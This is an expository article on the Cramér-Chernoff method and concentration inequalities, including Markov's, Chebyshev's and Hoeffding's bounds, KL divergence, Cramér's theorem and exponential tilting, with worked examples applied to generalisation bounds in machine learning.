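# The Cramér-Chernoff method, concentration inequalities and generalisation bounds

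## Learning from a sample and the gap between training error and true error

The Cramér-Chernoff method is a technique for bounding the probability that a random quantity lands far from its mean. It is most useful for sums and averages of many independent terms. Hoeffding's, Bennett's and Bernstein's inequalities, which are all examples of concentration inequalities, can be derived from it. People use concentration inequalities when they have to estimate a population average from a sample average.

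In machine learning, concentration inequalities are used mainly to prove generalisation bounds. A learning algorithm uses a finite set of data to pick a rule for making predictions, and its user wants to know how often the rule will err on new data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on that error rate, valid except with some small probability that the user fixes in advance.

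### The setting

An example z is usually a pair: an input x and the correct answer y, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. A predictor h turns inputs into answers. The loss ℓ(h, z) is a number between 0 and 1 for how badly h does on z. In classification the usual choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but other losses make sense when some mistakes cost more than others. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, gives the case of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A missed fire costs the house and a false alarm costs the 2,000 kroner of calling out the brigade. (Dividing both by 3,000,000 brings this loss into the range from 0 to 1.)

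Examples come from a probability distribution that nobody knows. The risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from that distribution. Under the zero-one loss it is simply the probability that h gets the next example wrong, which people also call the true error. The learner cannot compute it. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n examples of the sample:

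L̂(h) = (1/n) [ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)].

The training error L̂(h) is the error of the predictor h on the n examples the algorithm learned from. The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h), where L(h) is the true error. A positive gap is worrying because the predictor's error on the sample is lower than its true error.

This analysis assumes that the n examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that future examples come from the same distribution. Seldin shows why the second assumption matters with the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but the model's accuracy can still change dramatically. A generalisation bound does not account for this kind of shift.

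### Why choosing on the data breaks the average

If we fix a predictor h before drawing the sample, its losses on the n examples are independent random variables, each with mean L(h). By linearity of expectation, their average L̂(h) satisfies E[L̂(h)] = L(h), so the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the risk. With the zero-one loss, each example is like a flip of a coin that lands on "error" with probability L(h), and L̂(h) is the fraction of errors in n flips. We still need to determine how far that fraction can stray from L(h).

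A learning algorithm, however, chooses from a set of candidate predictors, the hypothesis class H, and typically keeps the candidate ĥ with the lowest empirical risk on the sample. The calculation above holds for a fixed predictor but fails for ĥ, because ĥ depends on the same examples that the empirical risk averages over. If one of them were replaced by another draw, the algorithm might keep a different predictor. The examples in the sample are therefore not interchangeable with fresh ones, and L̂(ĥ) is generally lower than the true risk of ĥ.

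Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's-eye by luck, and with enough poor archers, at least one probably will. Suppose a million predictors answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin tosses, so each has a true error of 1/2, and the sample has 20 examples. A given predictor gets all 20 right with probability 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million, but the probability that at least one of the million does is about 61%. When that happens, the algorithm keeps a predictor with an empirical risk of zero and a true error of 1/2.

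The gap between training error and risk can be larger for richer classes of functions. The one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest example in the sample, always has zero training error (barring identical inputs with different answers), because the closest example to each sample point is the point itself. Its risk is rarely zero. In *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi describe an extreme case, a function that gives the right answer on every example in the sample and the wrong answer everywhere else. If inputs practically never repeat, this function has a training error of 0 and a risk of 1, the largest possible gap.

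The argument for a fixed predictor still holds. Each fixed h has a small set of bad samples, on which L̂(h) is far from L(h). But these sets differ between predictors, and if the class is large enough, every sample is bad for some predictor in it.

One solution is to measure the error of ĥ on fresh data, but this works only if the data played no part in choosing ĥ. Seldin describes someone who tunes a nearest-neighbour rule, dislikes its error on a test set, trains a neural network instead, and prefers the network because its test error is lower. The network's test error is now a biased estimate, because the test set helped to select the network. The other solution is to prove a statement that holds for all predictors in H at once, and so for whichever one the algorithm chooses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the standard name for this, uniform convergence, and the later sections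 on hypothesis classes explain how to get it.

### Probably approximately correct

A guarantee of this kind cannot be certain, because the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, just as a fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row. It also cannot promise a perfect predictor, because some cases are too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) includes both limits in its definition of learning. A class of concepts is learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm produces, with high probability, a program that is almost always right. Valiant used a single number to set both limits. If that number is 100, the algorithm fails with probability at most 1/100, and otherwise the program it produces errs with probability at most 1/100. Valiant notes that two separate numbers would be more precise.

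Later authors used separate parameters for accuracy and confidence. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls the criterion "probably approximately correct" (PAC) identification, where "approximately correct" refers to the accuracy parameter ε and "probably" to the confidence parameter δ. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) requires a PAC learner for a class of functions to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose risk is at most ε. This must hold for every distribution of inputs, every target function in the class, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The definition also limits the number of examples and the running time, and these limits may depend on ε, δ and the size of the problem.

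Generalisation bounds keep ε and δ and drop most of the rest. They usually don't assume that some function in the class gets every answer right, and they don't mention running time. A typical one reads: with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ε.

Here ε bounds the gap between the risk and the empirical risk, rather than the risk itself as before. For a fixed predictor h, the risk L(h) is an unknown constant, while the empirical risk L̂(h) is random because it depends on the sample. With δ = 0.05, the bound therefore means that for at least 95% of the samples that could be drawn, the empirical risk understates the risk by at most ε. The 95% is not the probability that the risk lies below the number computed from the one sample in hand.

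### Markov's and Chebyshev's inequalities

The simplest tool for finding ε is Markov's inequality. If X is a random quantity that is never negative, and a is a positive number, then

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

To prove it, let I be 1 when X ≥ a and 0 otherwise. Then I ≤ X/a in both cases, and taking expectations gives P(X ≥ a) = E[I] ≤ E[X]/a.

Markov's inequality is weak by itself. Seldin uses it to bound the probability of getting eight or more heads in ten flips of a fair coin. The bound is 5/8, while the exact probability is 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The inequality is weaker still for an average of n losses. It bounds P(L̂(h) ≥ L(h) + ε) by L(h)/(L(h) + ε), which does not contain n, so collecting more data does not tighten the bound.

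But Markov's inequality holds for any non-negative quantity, and one is free to choose which quantity to put into it. Chebyshev's inequality comes from choosing the squared distance from the mean, (X − E[X])², whose expectation is the variance:

P(|X − E[X]| ≥ a) = P((X − E[X])² ≥ a²) ≤ Var(X)/a².

For the ten coin flips the variance is 2.5 and the distance from the mean is 3, which gives 28%. That is still far from 5.5%, but better than 5/8.

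The gain is larger for averages. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of L̂(h) is the variance of a single loss divided by n. A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, because its square is never larger than the loss itself, and so its variance is at most L(h) − L(h)², which peaks at 1/4 when L(h) = 1/2. Hence, for a fixed predictor,

P(|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

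This bound does shrink as the sample grows, and it gives a first answer to a problem that later sections will return to. Somebody trains a classifier, freezes it, and runs it on 1,000 fresh examples, where it makes 20 errors, an empirical risk of 2%. To bound the true error with a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05, we set 1/(4nε²) equal to 0.05 with n = 1,000, which gives ε = √0.005, or about 0.071. The true error is therefore at most about 9.1%, with probability at least 95%.

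This bound is correct but loose, at more than four times the observed rate. Some of the slack comes from using 1/4, the variance of a fair coin, when the loss of a classifier that errs 2% of the time has a variance of about 0.02. The rest comes from the dependence on δ, since the margin grows like 1/√δ and is already 1.58 at δ = 0.0001. A bound above 100% on an error rate is vacuous because it holds without any data.

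### KL divergence

Chebyshev's inequality measures the distance between observed and true error by plain subtraction, which treats a step from 2% to 4% like a step from 50% to 52%. A better measure for this purpose is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy. For two probability distributions Q and P it is the expected value, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

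KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln(dQ/dP)],

which for distributions over a finite set is the sum of Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q gives weight to an outcome that P rules out. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since KL(Q‖P) and KL(P‖Q) generally differ.

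When the two distributions are coin flips with probabilities q and p of landing on "error", the divergence reduces to the binary kl:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If the observed error is 2% and the true error is 4%, then kl(0.02‖0.04) = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.04) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.96) ≈ −0.0139 + 0.0202 = 0.0063. Swapping the arguments gives kl(0.04‖0.02) ≈ 0.0079. For an observed error of 50% and a true error of 52%, the divergence is about 0.0008, about an eighth of the first value, although the two errors again differ by two percentage points.

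This measure is preferred because it bounds the probability of a given number of errors. Seldin shows that the probability of exactly k errors in n independent trials, when the true error rate is p, is at most e^(−n·kl(k/n‖p)) and at least that number divided by n + 1. With k = 20, n = 1,000 and p = 0.04, the exponent is −6.34, so a classifier with a true error of 4% makes exactly 20 errors in 1,000 with probability at most 0.0018.

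### A million predictors at once

The running example concerns one frozen classifier. To say something about a predictor that an algorithm chose, one has to control many predictors together, and the basic tool for that is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_M) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_M).

The union bound holds whether or not the events are independent. Here, each event is that the sample is bad for a particular predictor, meaning that the predictor's empirical risk differs from its true risk by ε or more. If each of the M predictors has probability at most δ/M of a bad sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample is good for all of them, including the one the algorithm selects.

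With a million predictors and δ = 0.05, each may fail with probability at most 0.00000005. The number of examples needed to meet that limit depends on how fast the tail bound for a single predictor falls as n grows. The table gives this number for a margin of ε = 0.05, first with Chebyshev's bound and then with Hoeffding's inequality, an exponential bound of e^(−2nε²) that is proved later.

| Tail bound for one predictor | Examples needed for 1 predictor | Examples needed for 1,000,000 predictors |
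|---|---|---|
| 1/(4nε²) | 2,000 | 2,000,000,000 |
| e^(−2nε²) | 600 | 3,363 |

(The exponential bound covers only the case where the empirical risk is too low. Covering both directions, as Chebyshev's does, takes about 140 more examples.)

Under Chebyshev's bound, the sample has to grow in proportion to the number of predictors, so comparing a million of them takes two billion labelled examples, which is impractical. The exponential bound requires the sample to grow only with the logarithm of that number, so it can handle much larger classes. A predictor with 100 on-off settings belongs to a class of 2¹⁰⁰ members, roughly 10³⁰, and 14,463 examples are enough for that class. The Cramér-Chernoff method obtains tail bounds of this kind by applying Markov's inequality to an exponential, whereas Chebyshev's inequality comes from applying it to a square.

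## How the Cramér-Chernoff method works

The Cramér-Chernoff method uses an exponential rather than a square for two reasons. First, an exponential grows faster than any power, so it separates large deviations from small ones more sharply. Second, the exponential of a sum is a product, whose expectation is easy to compute when the terms are independent.

### The steps

Let Z be a random quantity with mean zero, such as the number of errors in a sample minus its expected value, and let t be a positive number. We want an upper bound on P(Z ≥ t).

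Choose any λ > 0. Since e^(λx) increases with x, Z reaches t exactly when e^(λZ) reaches e^(λt). The second quantity is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it:

P(Z ≥ t) = P(e^(λZ) ≥ e^(λt)) ≤ e^(−λt) E[e^(λZ)].

The expectation on the right, as a function of λ, is the moment generating function of Z. If Z is a sum X₁ + … + Xₙ of independent terms, it splits into factors:

E[e^(λZ)] = E[e^(λX₁)] × … × E[e^(λXₙ)].

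A problem about the sum is now a problem about its individual terms. The last step is to choose λ. The probability on the left does not depend on λ, and the inequality holds for every positive λ, so we may take the λ that makes the right side smallest:

P(Z ≥ t) ≤ min over λ > 0 of e^(−λt) E[e^(λZ)].

For the lower tail, P(Z ≤ −t), the same steps apply to −Z.

### Eight heads in ten tosses

Markov's inequality gave a bound of 0.625 on the probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, while the exact probability is about 0.055. To apply the Cramér-Chernoff method, let W start at 1 and quadruple with every head, so that W = e^(λ × heads) with e^λ = 4. Each toss multiplies W by 4 or by 1, an average factor of 2.5, so after ten independent tosses E[W] = 2.5¹⁰ ≈ 9,537. If there are eight or more heads, W is at least 4⁸ = 65,536. By Markov's inequality, the probability of that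 is at most 9,537/65,536, or about 0.146.

Other multipliers also give valid bounds, but worse ones:

| Multiplier per head, e^λ | Bound on P(8 or more heads) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 0.203 |

A small multiplier makes the value for eight heads only slightly larger than the value for five, while a large one lets the rare outcomes of nine or ten heads dominate the expectation and inflate it.

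For ten tosses, the exponential bound of 0.146 is a modest improvement on Chebyshev's 0.28. For 80 or more heads in 100 tosses, Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.028, while the exponential bound is 0.146 raised to the tenth power, or about four in a billion.

### The cumulant generating function and the Cramér transform

Products are easier to handle as sums, so the usual notation takes logarithms. The cumulant generating function of the centred variable Z is

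ψ(λ) = ln E[e^(λZ)],

and the bound for a single λ becomes e^(−(λt − ψ(λ))). The best λ maximises λt − ψ(λ), and the largest value is the Cramér transform:

ψ*(t) = max over λ ≥ 0 of (λt − ψ(λ)), so that P(Z ≥ t) ≤ e^(−ψ*(t)).

Strictly, ψ*(t) is a supremum, since the largest value may be approached without being reached. On a graph, it is the greatest height of the line λt above the curve ψ(λ). The standard textbook, *Concentration inequalities* (Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart, 2012), gives the properties of ψ that make this maximum easy to find.

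One property is additivity. If X and Y are independent, then E[e^(λ(X+Y))] = E[e^(λX)] E[e^(λY)], and taking logarithms gives ψ_(X+Y)(λ) = ψ_X(λ) + ψ_Y(λ). For n independent terms with the same distribution, the function for the sum is therefore nψ_X(λ). The sum reaches nt when the average reaches t, so

P(average of X₁, …, Xₙ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−nψ*_X(t)).

The exponent is proportional to the sample size, so the bound decreases exponentially as the sample grows. This is why a few thousand examples were enough for a million predictors in the first section.

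Another property is convexity: the curve ψ never bends downwards. This follows from Hölder's inequality, by which E[U^θ V^(1−θ)] ≤ E[U]^θ E[V]^(1−θ) for non-negative U and V and θ between 0 and 1. With U = e^(λZ) and V = e^(μZ) it gives

E[e^((θλ + (1−θ)μ)Z)] ≤ E[e^(λZ)]^θ E[e^(μZ)]^(1−θ),

and the logarithm of both sides is the definition of convexity, ψ(θλ + (1−θ)μ) ≤ θψ(λ) + (1−θ)ψ(μ). Because ψ is convex, λt − ψ(λ) has no false peaks, and any λ at which its slope is zero is the best one. That λ solves ψ′(λ) = t.

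When ψ is finite on both sides of zero, we have ψ(0) = 0, the slope ψ′(0) equals the mean of Z, which is zero, and ψ″(0) equals the variance σ². So ψ(λ) is close to λ²σ²/2 for small λ. For any positive t, λt is therefore greater than ψ(λ) when λ is positive and small enough, which makes the exponent ψ*(t) positive. For small t, ψ*(t) is close to t²/(2σ²), whatever the distribution of Z.

### From a tail bound to a margin of error

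A tail bound fixes the deviation t and limits its probability. A generalisation bound fixes the failure probability δ and needs the deviation. To get from one to the other, set e^(ψ(λ) − λt) equal to δ and solve for t. For each λ this gives a threshold that Z reaches with probability at most δ, and the lowest threshold is the most useful. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Z ≤ inf over λ > 0 of (ψ(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

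(If no single λ attains the infimum, a limiting argument gives the same conclusion.) We can take the infimum because ψ and δ, and therefore the best λ, are fixed before anyone sees the data. Choosing λ after seeing the sample requires a further argument, given in a later section.

For the average of n independent copies of X, the margin is

inf over λ > 0 of [ψ_X(λ)/λ + ln(1/δ)/(nλ)].

As λ grows, the first term increases and the second decreases, and the best λ balances them. For normal variables with standard deviation σ, where ψ_X(λ) = λ²σ²/2, the balance is at λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)), and the margin is

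σ √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

The margin shrinks like 1/√n, as it did under Chebyshev's inequality, but it grows much more slowly as δ falls. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies Chebyshev's margin by 22 and this one by 1.75.

### Normal, Poisson and Bernoulli variables

Three distributions have transforms in closed form, and most of the inequalities in the coming sections compare an unknown loss with one of them.

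| Centred variable | ψ(λ) | Best λ | ψ*(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance σ² | λ²σ²/2 | t/σ² | t²/(2σ²) |
| Poisson, mean ν | ν(e^λ − λ − 1) | ln(1 + t/ν) | ν h(t/ν) |
| Bernoulli, probability p | ln(1 − p + pe^λ) − λp | ln[a(1 − p)/(p(1 − a))], where a = p + t | kl(p + t‖p) |

Here h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

If Z is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², completing the square in the integral for E[e^(λZ)] gives e^(λ²σ²/2). The expression λt − λ²σ²/2 is largest at λ = t/σ², where it equals t²/(2σ²).

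A Poisson variable Y counts rare events, such as the errors of a very accurate classifier in a large sample. It takes the value k with probability e^(−ν)νᵏ/k!, so

E[e^(λY)] = e^(−ν) Σ (νe^λ)ᵏ/k! = e^(ν(e^λ − 1)).

Subtracting the mean ν from Y subtracts λν from the logarithm, which gives the ψ in the table. Solving ψ′(λ) = ν(e^λ − 1) = t gives λ = ln(1 + t/ν). Substituting this into λt − ψ(λ) gives (ν + t) ln(1 + t/ν) − t, which is ν h(t/ν).

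For small u, h(u) is close to u²/2, so the Poisson exponent is close to t²/(2ν), the exponent of a normal variable with the same variance. For large t it grows only like t ln(t/ν), so large counts are more likely than the normal formula gives. For a Poisson variable with mean 20, the bound on the probability of a count of 40 or more is e^(−7.73), about 0.00044, and the exact probability is about 0.000053. The normal formula gives e^(−10), about 0.000045, which is below the exact probability and therefore not a valid bound. Wellner (2018), in *The Cramér-Chernoff method*, replaces the Poisson exponent with the simpler and slightly smaller t²/(2(ν + t/3)), which changes from roughly quadratic in t when t is small compared with ν to roughly linear when t is much larger.

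A Bernoulli variable is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, like the zero-one loss of a fixed predictor whose risk is p. At the best λ, the factor 1 − p + pe^λ simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − a), and λa minus its logarithm is

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) = kl(a‖p).

The binary kl therefore comes out of the calculation without anyone having put it in. For n independent trials with a > p,

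P(observed frequency ≥ a) ≤ e^(−n·kl(a‖p)).

In the coin example, n = 10, p = 0.5 and a = 0.8, so kl(0.8‖0.5) ≈ 0.1927 and the bound is e^(−1.927) ≈ 0.146, as before.

The lower tail has the same form, with a below p. In the first section, a classifier with a true error of 4% made exactly 20 errors in 1,000 examples with probability at most e^(−6.34) ≈ 0.0018. The Cramér-Chernoff bound gives the same upper limit for the probability of 20 errors or fewer, the relevant event when an empirical risk looks too good. The exact probability of that event is about 0.0003.

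### Cramér's theorem

These bounds are about three times the true probability for the coin and six times for the classifier. No better exponent is possible for sums of independent, identically distributed terms.

Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who worked on insurance all his life, found this out. Cramér's *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* appeared in French in 1938, and Hugo Touchette translated it into English in 2018. An insurer's total payout is a sum of many claims. The central limit theorem, by which such a sum is approximately normal, describes deviations of order √n. Cramér needed the probability of deviations of order n, which are the ones that can ruin an insurer, and there the normal approximation generally has the wrong exponent. The result, in modern form, is that

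(1/n) ln P(average of X₁, …, Xₙ ≥ t) → −ψ*(t) as n grows.

The Cramér-Chernoff bound shows that the left side is at most −ψ*(t) for every n. By the theorem, the limit equals −ψ*(t), so no bound of the form e^(−cn) with c > ψ*(t) can hold for all n. Cramér also expanded the exponent in powers of z = t/σ, starting with z²/2 − sz³/6, where s is the skewness of the distribution. The first term is the exponent for a normal distribution, and the second lowers the exponent when the skewness is positive, as it is for Poisson variables.

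Herman Chernoff published the upper bound in 1952, in work comparing statistical tests by how fast their error probabilities fall as the sample size grows, and credited the proof to Herman Rubin. Exponential tail bounds predate even Cramér's 1938 work, and Boucheron and colleagues also count Bernstein, Craig (1933) and Uspensky (1937) among the pioneers. *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (2025) notes that "Chernoff" and "Hoeffding" often refer to the same bound, because Hoeffding's strongest theorem reduces to a Chernoff bound for coin flips.

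### Why the exponent is exact

The upper half of Cramér's theorem is the four-step argument above. The lower half needs a different idea, exponential tilting, which Cramér credits to a 1932 paper by the actuary Esscher. Tilting replaces the distribution of X by one that multiplies the probability of each value x by e^(λx) and then rescales so that the total is 1:

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^(λx − ψ(λ)).

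Tilting makes large values more likely. Differentiating ψ shows that the tilted variable has mean ψ′(λ) and variance ψ″(λ). If λ solves ψ′(λ) = t, the tilted mean is t, so an average of t or more is no longer unusual. For the fair coin with e^λ = 4, tails and heads have weights in the ratio 1 to 4, so the tilted coin lands heads 80% of the time. The probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses is then 0.68.

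To return to the original distribution, undo the reweighting. Let S be the sum of the n terms. Each possible sample has its tilted probability multiplied by e^(−λS + nψ(λ)), and this factor equals e^(−nψ*(t)) e^(−λ(S − nt)). Hence

P(S ≥ nt) = e^(−nψ*(t)) × Ẽ[e^(−λ(S − nt)); S ≥ nt],

where Ẽ is the expectation under the tilted distribution and the semicolon restricts it to samples with S ≥ nt. This is an equation, with nothing lost. On those samples the exponential inside the expectation is at most 1, which proves the Cramér-Chernoff bound a second time.

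For the lower bound, keep only the samples with S between nt and nt + √n. By the central limit theorem, their tilted probability approaches some constant above zero, because S has tilted mean nt and a spread of order √n. Call a slightly smaller constant c. On these samples the exponential is at least e^(−λ√n), so for large n

P(S ≥ nt) ≥ c e^(−nψ*(t) − λ√n).

When we take logarithms and divide by n, the terms with c and √n tend to zero as n grows, leaving −ψ*(t). *Subgaussian random variables, Hoeffding's inequality, and Cramér's large deviation theorem* gives a full proof along these lines, including the cases where no λ solves ψ′(λ) = t.

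### The lost factor

The tilted expectation in the equation above is the part of the probability that the method throws away. In the coin example it is

0.302 + 0.268/4 + 0.107/16 ≈ 0.376,

where the numerators are the tilted probabilities of eight, nine and ten heads. Multiplying the bound of 0.1455 by 0.376 recovers the exact 0.0547.

The discarded factor shrinks as n grows. Under the tilted distribution, S spreads over a range of order √n, but e^(−λ(S − nt)) is sizeable only when S is within a few multiples of 1/λ of nt, so the tilted probability of landing there is of order 1/√n. Cramér found that the factor approaches 1/(λσ̃√(2πn)), where σ̃ is the tilted standard deviation, when the distribution is at least partly continuous, which excludes coin tosses. Bahadur and Rao covered coin tosses in 1960. *Improving Pearson's chi-squared test* (2023) explains that their theorem describes the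 tail probability itself, not only its exponent as Cramér's theorem does.

| Event | Cramér-Chernoff bound | Exact probability | Exact ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more heads in 10 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 0.376 |
| 80 or more heads in 100 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.131 |
| 800 or more heads in 1,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸⁶ | 0.042 |

Every tenfold increase in the number of tosses divides the value in the last column by about √10. The bound for 1,000 tosses is 24 times too large, but this hardly matters when the probability has 85 zeros after the decimal point.

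In generalisation bounds, δ stays fixed and the margin narrows as n grows, so the proportion by which the method overstates the margin depends on δ and hardly on n. For a normal variable and δ = 0.05, the method gives a margin of √(2 ln 20) ≈ 2.45 standard deviations, while the exact margin is 1.64, so the method's margin is about 50% too wide. A union bound over a million predictors gives each predictor δ = 0.00000005, and the two margins become 5.80 and 5.33, a difference of only 9%. The method is therefore most accurate for the very small failure probabilities that a union bound over a large class requires.

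Direct calculation gives better bounds for particular distributions. Wellner gives two sharper bounds for a standard normal variable, e^(−z²/2)/2 and e^(−z²/2)/(z√(2π)), the second of which includes the missing factor. Talagrand (1995), in *The missing factor in Hoeffding's inequalities*, restored a similar factor for sums of bounded variables, whose exact distribution is unknown. According to *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015), the proof combines the exponential bound with the change of measure from Cramér's theorem. *Sharp large deviation probabilities for sums of independent bounded random variables* (2012) describes the restored factor as of order 1/(1 + x) for a deviation of x standard deviations, provided x is not too large. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* notes that Talagrand's bound also contains a constant whose value is not explicit, so the bound can't be calculated directly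 from data.

### Moments do at least as well

Powers can give a tighter bound than the exponential when used in Markov's inequality. For a non-negative variable Y, each power q gives the bound P(Y ≥ t) ≤ E[Y^q]/t^q. The smallest of these moment bounds is never larger than the Cramér-Chernoff bound. Boucheron and colleagues cite Philips and Nelson (1995) for this result.

The proof expands the exponential as a power series:

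e^(−λt) E[e^(λY)] = Σ [e^(−λt)(λt)^q/q!] × E[Y^q]/t^q, summed over q = 0, 1, 2, …

The square brackets contain the Poisson probabilities with mean λt, which add up to 1. The exponential bound is therefore a weighted average of the moment bounds, including the trivial bound of 1 at q = 0, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest of them. For the probability of eight or more heads in ten tosses, the best moment bound uses the eleventh power and gives 0.128, compared with 0.146 for the best exponential bound.

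Moment bounds are only slightly sharper here, and they are much harder to compute. The eleventh moment of a sum of n independent terms expands into many mixed products, whereas the moment generating function of the sum is the product of n factors. Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, gives this convenience as the reason for using Chernoff's method despite its looser bounds.

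### When the moment generating function is infinite

The method needs E[e^(λZ)] to be finite for at least one positive λ, but not necessarily for all. For example, if Z is exponentially distributed with mean 1, its moment generating function is finite only for λ below 1. The method still gives an exponential bound, using the best λ between 0 and 1.

For a Pareto variable, no positive λ works. Suppose P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Then

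E[e^(λX)] = ∫ e^(λx) · 3x⁻⁴ dx, taken from 1 to infinity,

and the integral diverges for every λ > 0, because e^(λx) eventually outgrows x⁴. So ψ(λ) is infinite for every positive λ, ψ*(t) is zero, and the bound is the trivial P ≤ 1. Chebyshev's inequality still works, since this variable has mean 3/2 and variance 3/4. For the average of n observations it gives 3/(4nt²).

No other choice of function would give a valid bound that decreases exponentially in n, because the true tail probability decreases more slowly than that. The average exceeds 3/2 + t whenever any one observation exceeds n(3/2 + t), and for large n the probability that at least one does is about 1/(n²(3/2 + t)³), which decreases only as 1/n².

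In other cases, the method fails even though other methods give useful bounds. A log-normal variable, the exponential of a normal one, has an infinite moment generating function for every positive λ. All its moments are finite, however, so moment bounds still apply, and they show that its tail probability falls faster than any negative power of t.

This difficulty never arises for a loss X between 0 and 1, because e^(λX) is then at most e^λ. But in practice the distribution of the loss is unknown, so ψ is unknown too, and we need an upper bound on ψ that holds for every distribution on the interval. A later section covers heavy-tailed losses.

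## Hoeffding's inequality and the relative-entropy bound for bounded observations

Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies an exponential bound, because among all variables on this interval with a given mean, the Bernoulli variable has the largest moment generating function.

### Comparing a bounded loss with a coin flip

Let X lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ. As a function of x, e^(λx) is convex, so between x = 0 and x = 1 its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints:

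e^(λx) ≤ 1 − x + xe^λ.

Putting X in place of x and taking expectations gives

E[e^(λX)] ≤ 1 − μ + μe^λ.

The right side is the moment generating function of a coin that gives 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Every bound that the method yields for the coin therefore holds for X too, and we can reuse the Bernoulli transform from the previous section. For the average of n independent variables of this kind,

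P(average ≥ μ + ε) ≤ e^(−n·kl(μ+ε‖μ)) and P(average ≤ μ − ε) ≤ e^(−n·kl(μ−ε‖μ)).

Kakade's *Hoeffding, Chernoff, Bennet, and Bernstein Bounds* makes the same comparison using derivatives. Both moment generating functions equal 1 at λ = 0, and for positive λ the one for X grows no faster than the other, since E[Xe^(λX)] ≤ E[X]e^λ.

The variables need not have the same mean. If their means are p₁, …, pₙ, the method gives the product of the factors 1 − pᵢ + pᵢe^λ. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so this product is at most (1 − μ + μe^λ)ⁿ, where μ is now the average of the pᵢ. Wassily Hoeffding proved the bound for unequal means in 1963, and *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* reproduces the argument.

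### Hoeffding's lemma

The kl bound is awkward to use by hand because the unknown mean appears inside a logarithm. Hoeffding's lemma replaces the coin's cumulant generating function with a quadratic that doesn't contain the mean at all. If Z has mean zero and lies between a and b, then for every real λ

ln E[e^(λZ)] ≤ λ²(b − a)²/8.

The proof starts with the same straight line, now drawn from a to b:

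e^(λz) ≤ [(b − z)e^(λa) + (z − a)e^(λb)]/(b − a).

Since E[Z] = 0, taking expectations leaves

E[e^(λZ)] ≤ [be^(λa) − ae^(λb)]/(b − a).

Write p = −a/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1, and u = λ(b − a). Then λa = −pu, and the right side becomes e^(−pu)(1 − p + pe^u). Its logarithm is

φ(u) = −pu + ln(1 − p + pe^u).

Let r = pe^u/(1 − p + pe^u). Differentiating twice gives

φ′(u) = r − p and φ″(u) = r(1 − r).

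At u = 0, r = p, so φ(0) and φ′(0) are both zero. Since r lies between 0 and 1, φ″(u) = r(1 − r) is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, φ(u) = u²φ″(θ)/2 for some θ between 0 and u, so φ(u) ≤ u²/8 = λ²(b − a)²/8, which proves the lemma.

The number r is the coin's probability of heads after exponential tilting, and r(1 − r) is the variance of the tilted coin. *Subgaussian random variables, Hoeffding's inequality, and Cramér's large deviation theorem* gives a proof, taken from Boucheron and colleagues' textbook, that tilts Z directly instead of a coin. The second derivative of ψ at λ is the variance of the tilted Z. Tilting changes the weights of Z's values but keeps them in the same interval of length b − a, so this variance is at most (b − a)²/4.

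### Hoeffding's inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent, with Xᵢ between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let V be the sum of the squared lengths (bᵢ − aᵢ)². Subtracting the mean from Xᵢ shifts its interval without changing the length, so the lemma covers each centred term. Cumulant generating functions add up over independent variables, which gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ²V/8 for the centred sum. The expression λt − λ²V/8 is largest at λ = 4t/V, where it equals 2t²/V. Hence

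P(X₁ + … + Xₙ exceeds its mean by t or more) ≤ e^(−2t²/V).

Applying this to −X₁, …, −Xₙ gives the same bound for the lower tail.

Because the lengths enter as squares, a few wide terms can dominate V. Suppose 90 of 100 terms have a range of length 1 and the other ten have a range of length 10. The ten wide terms contribute 1,000 of the total of 1,090, and with δ = 0.05 the margin for the sum is 40.4. The margin would be 122.4 if we used length 10 for every term.

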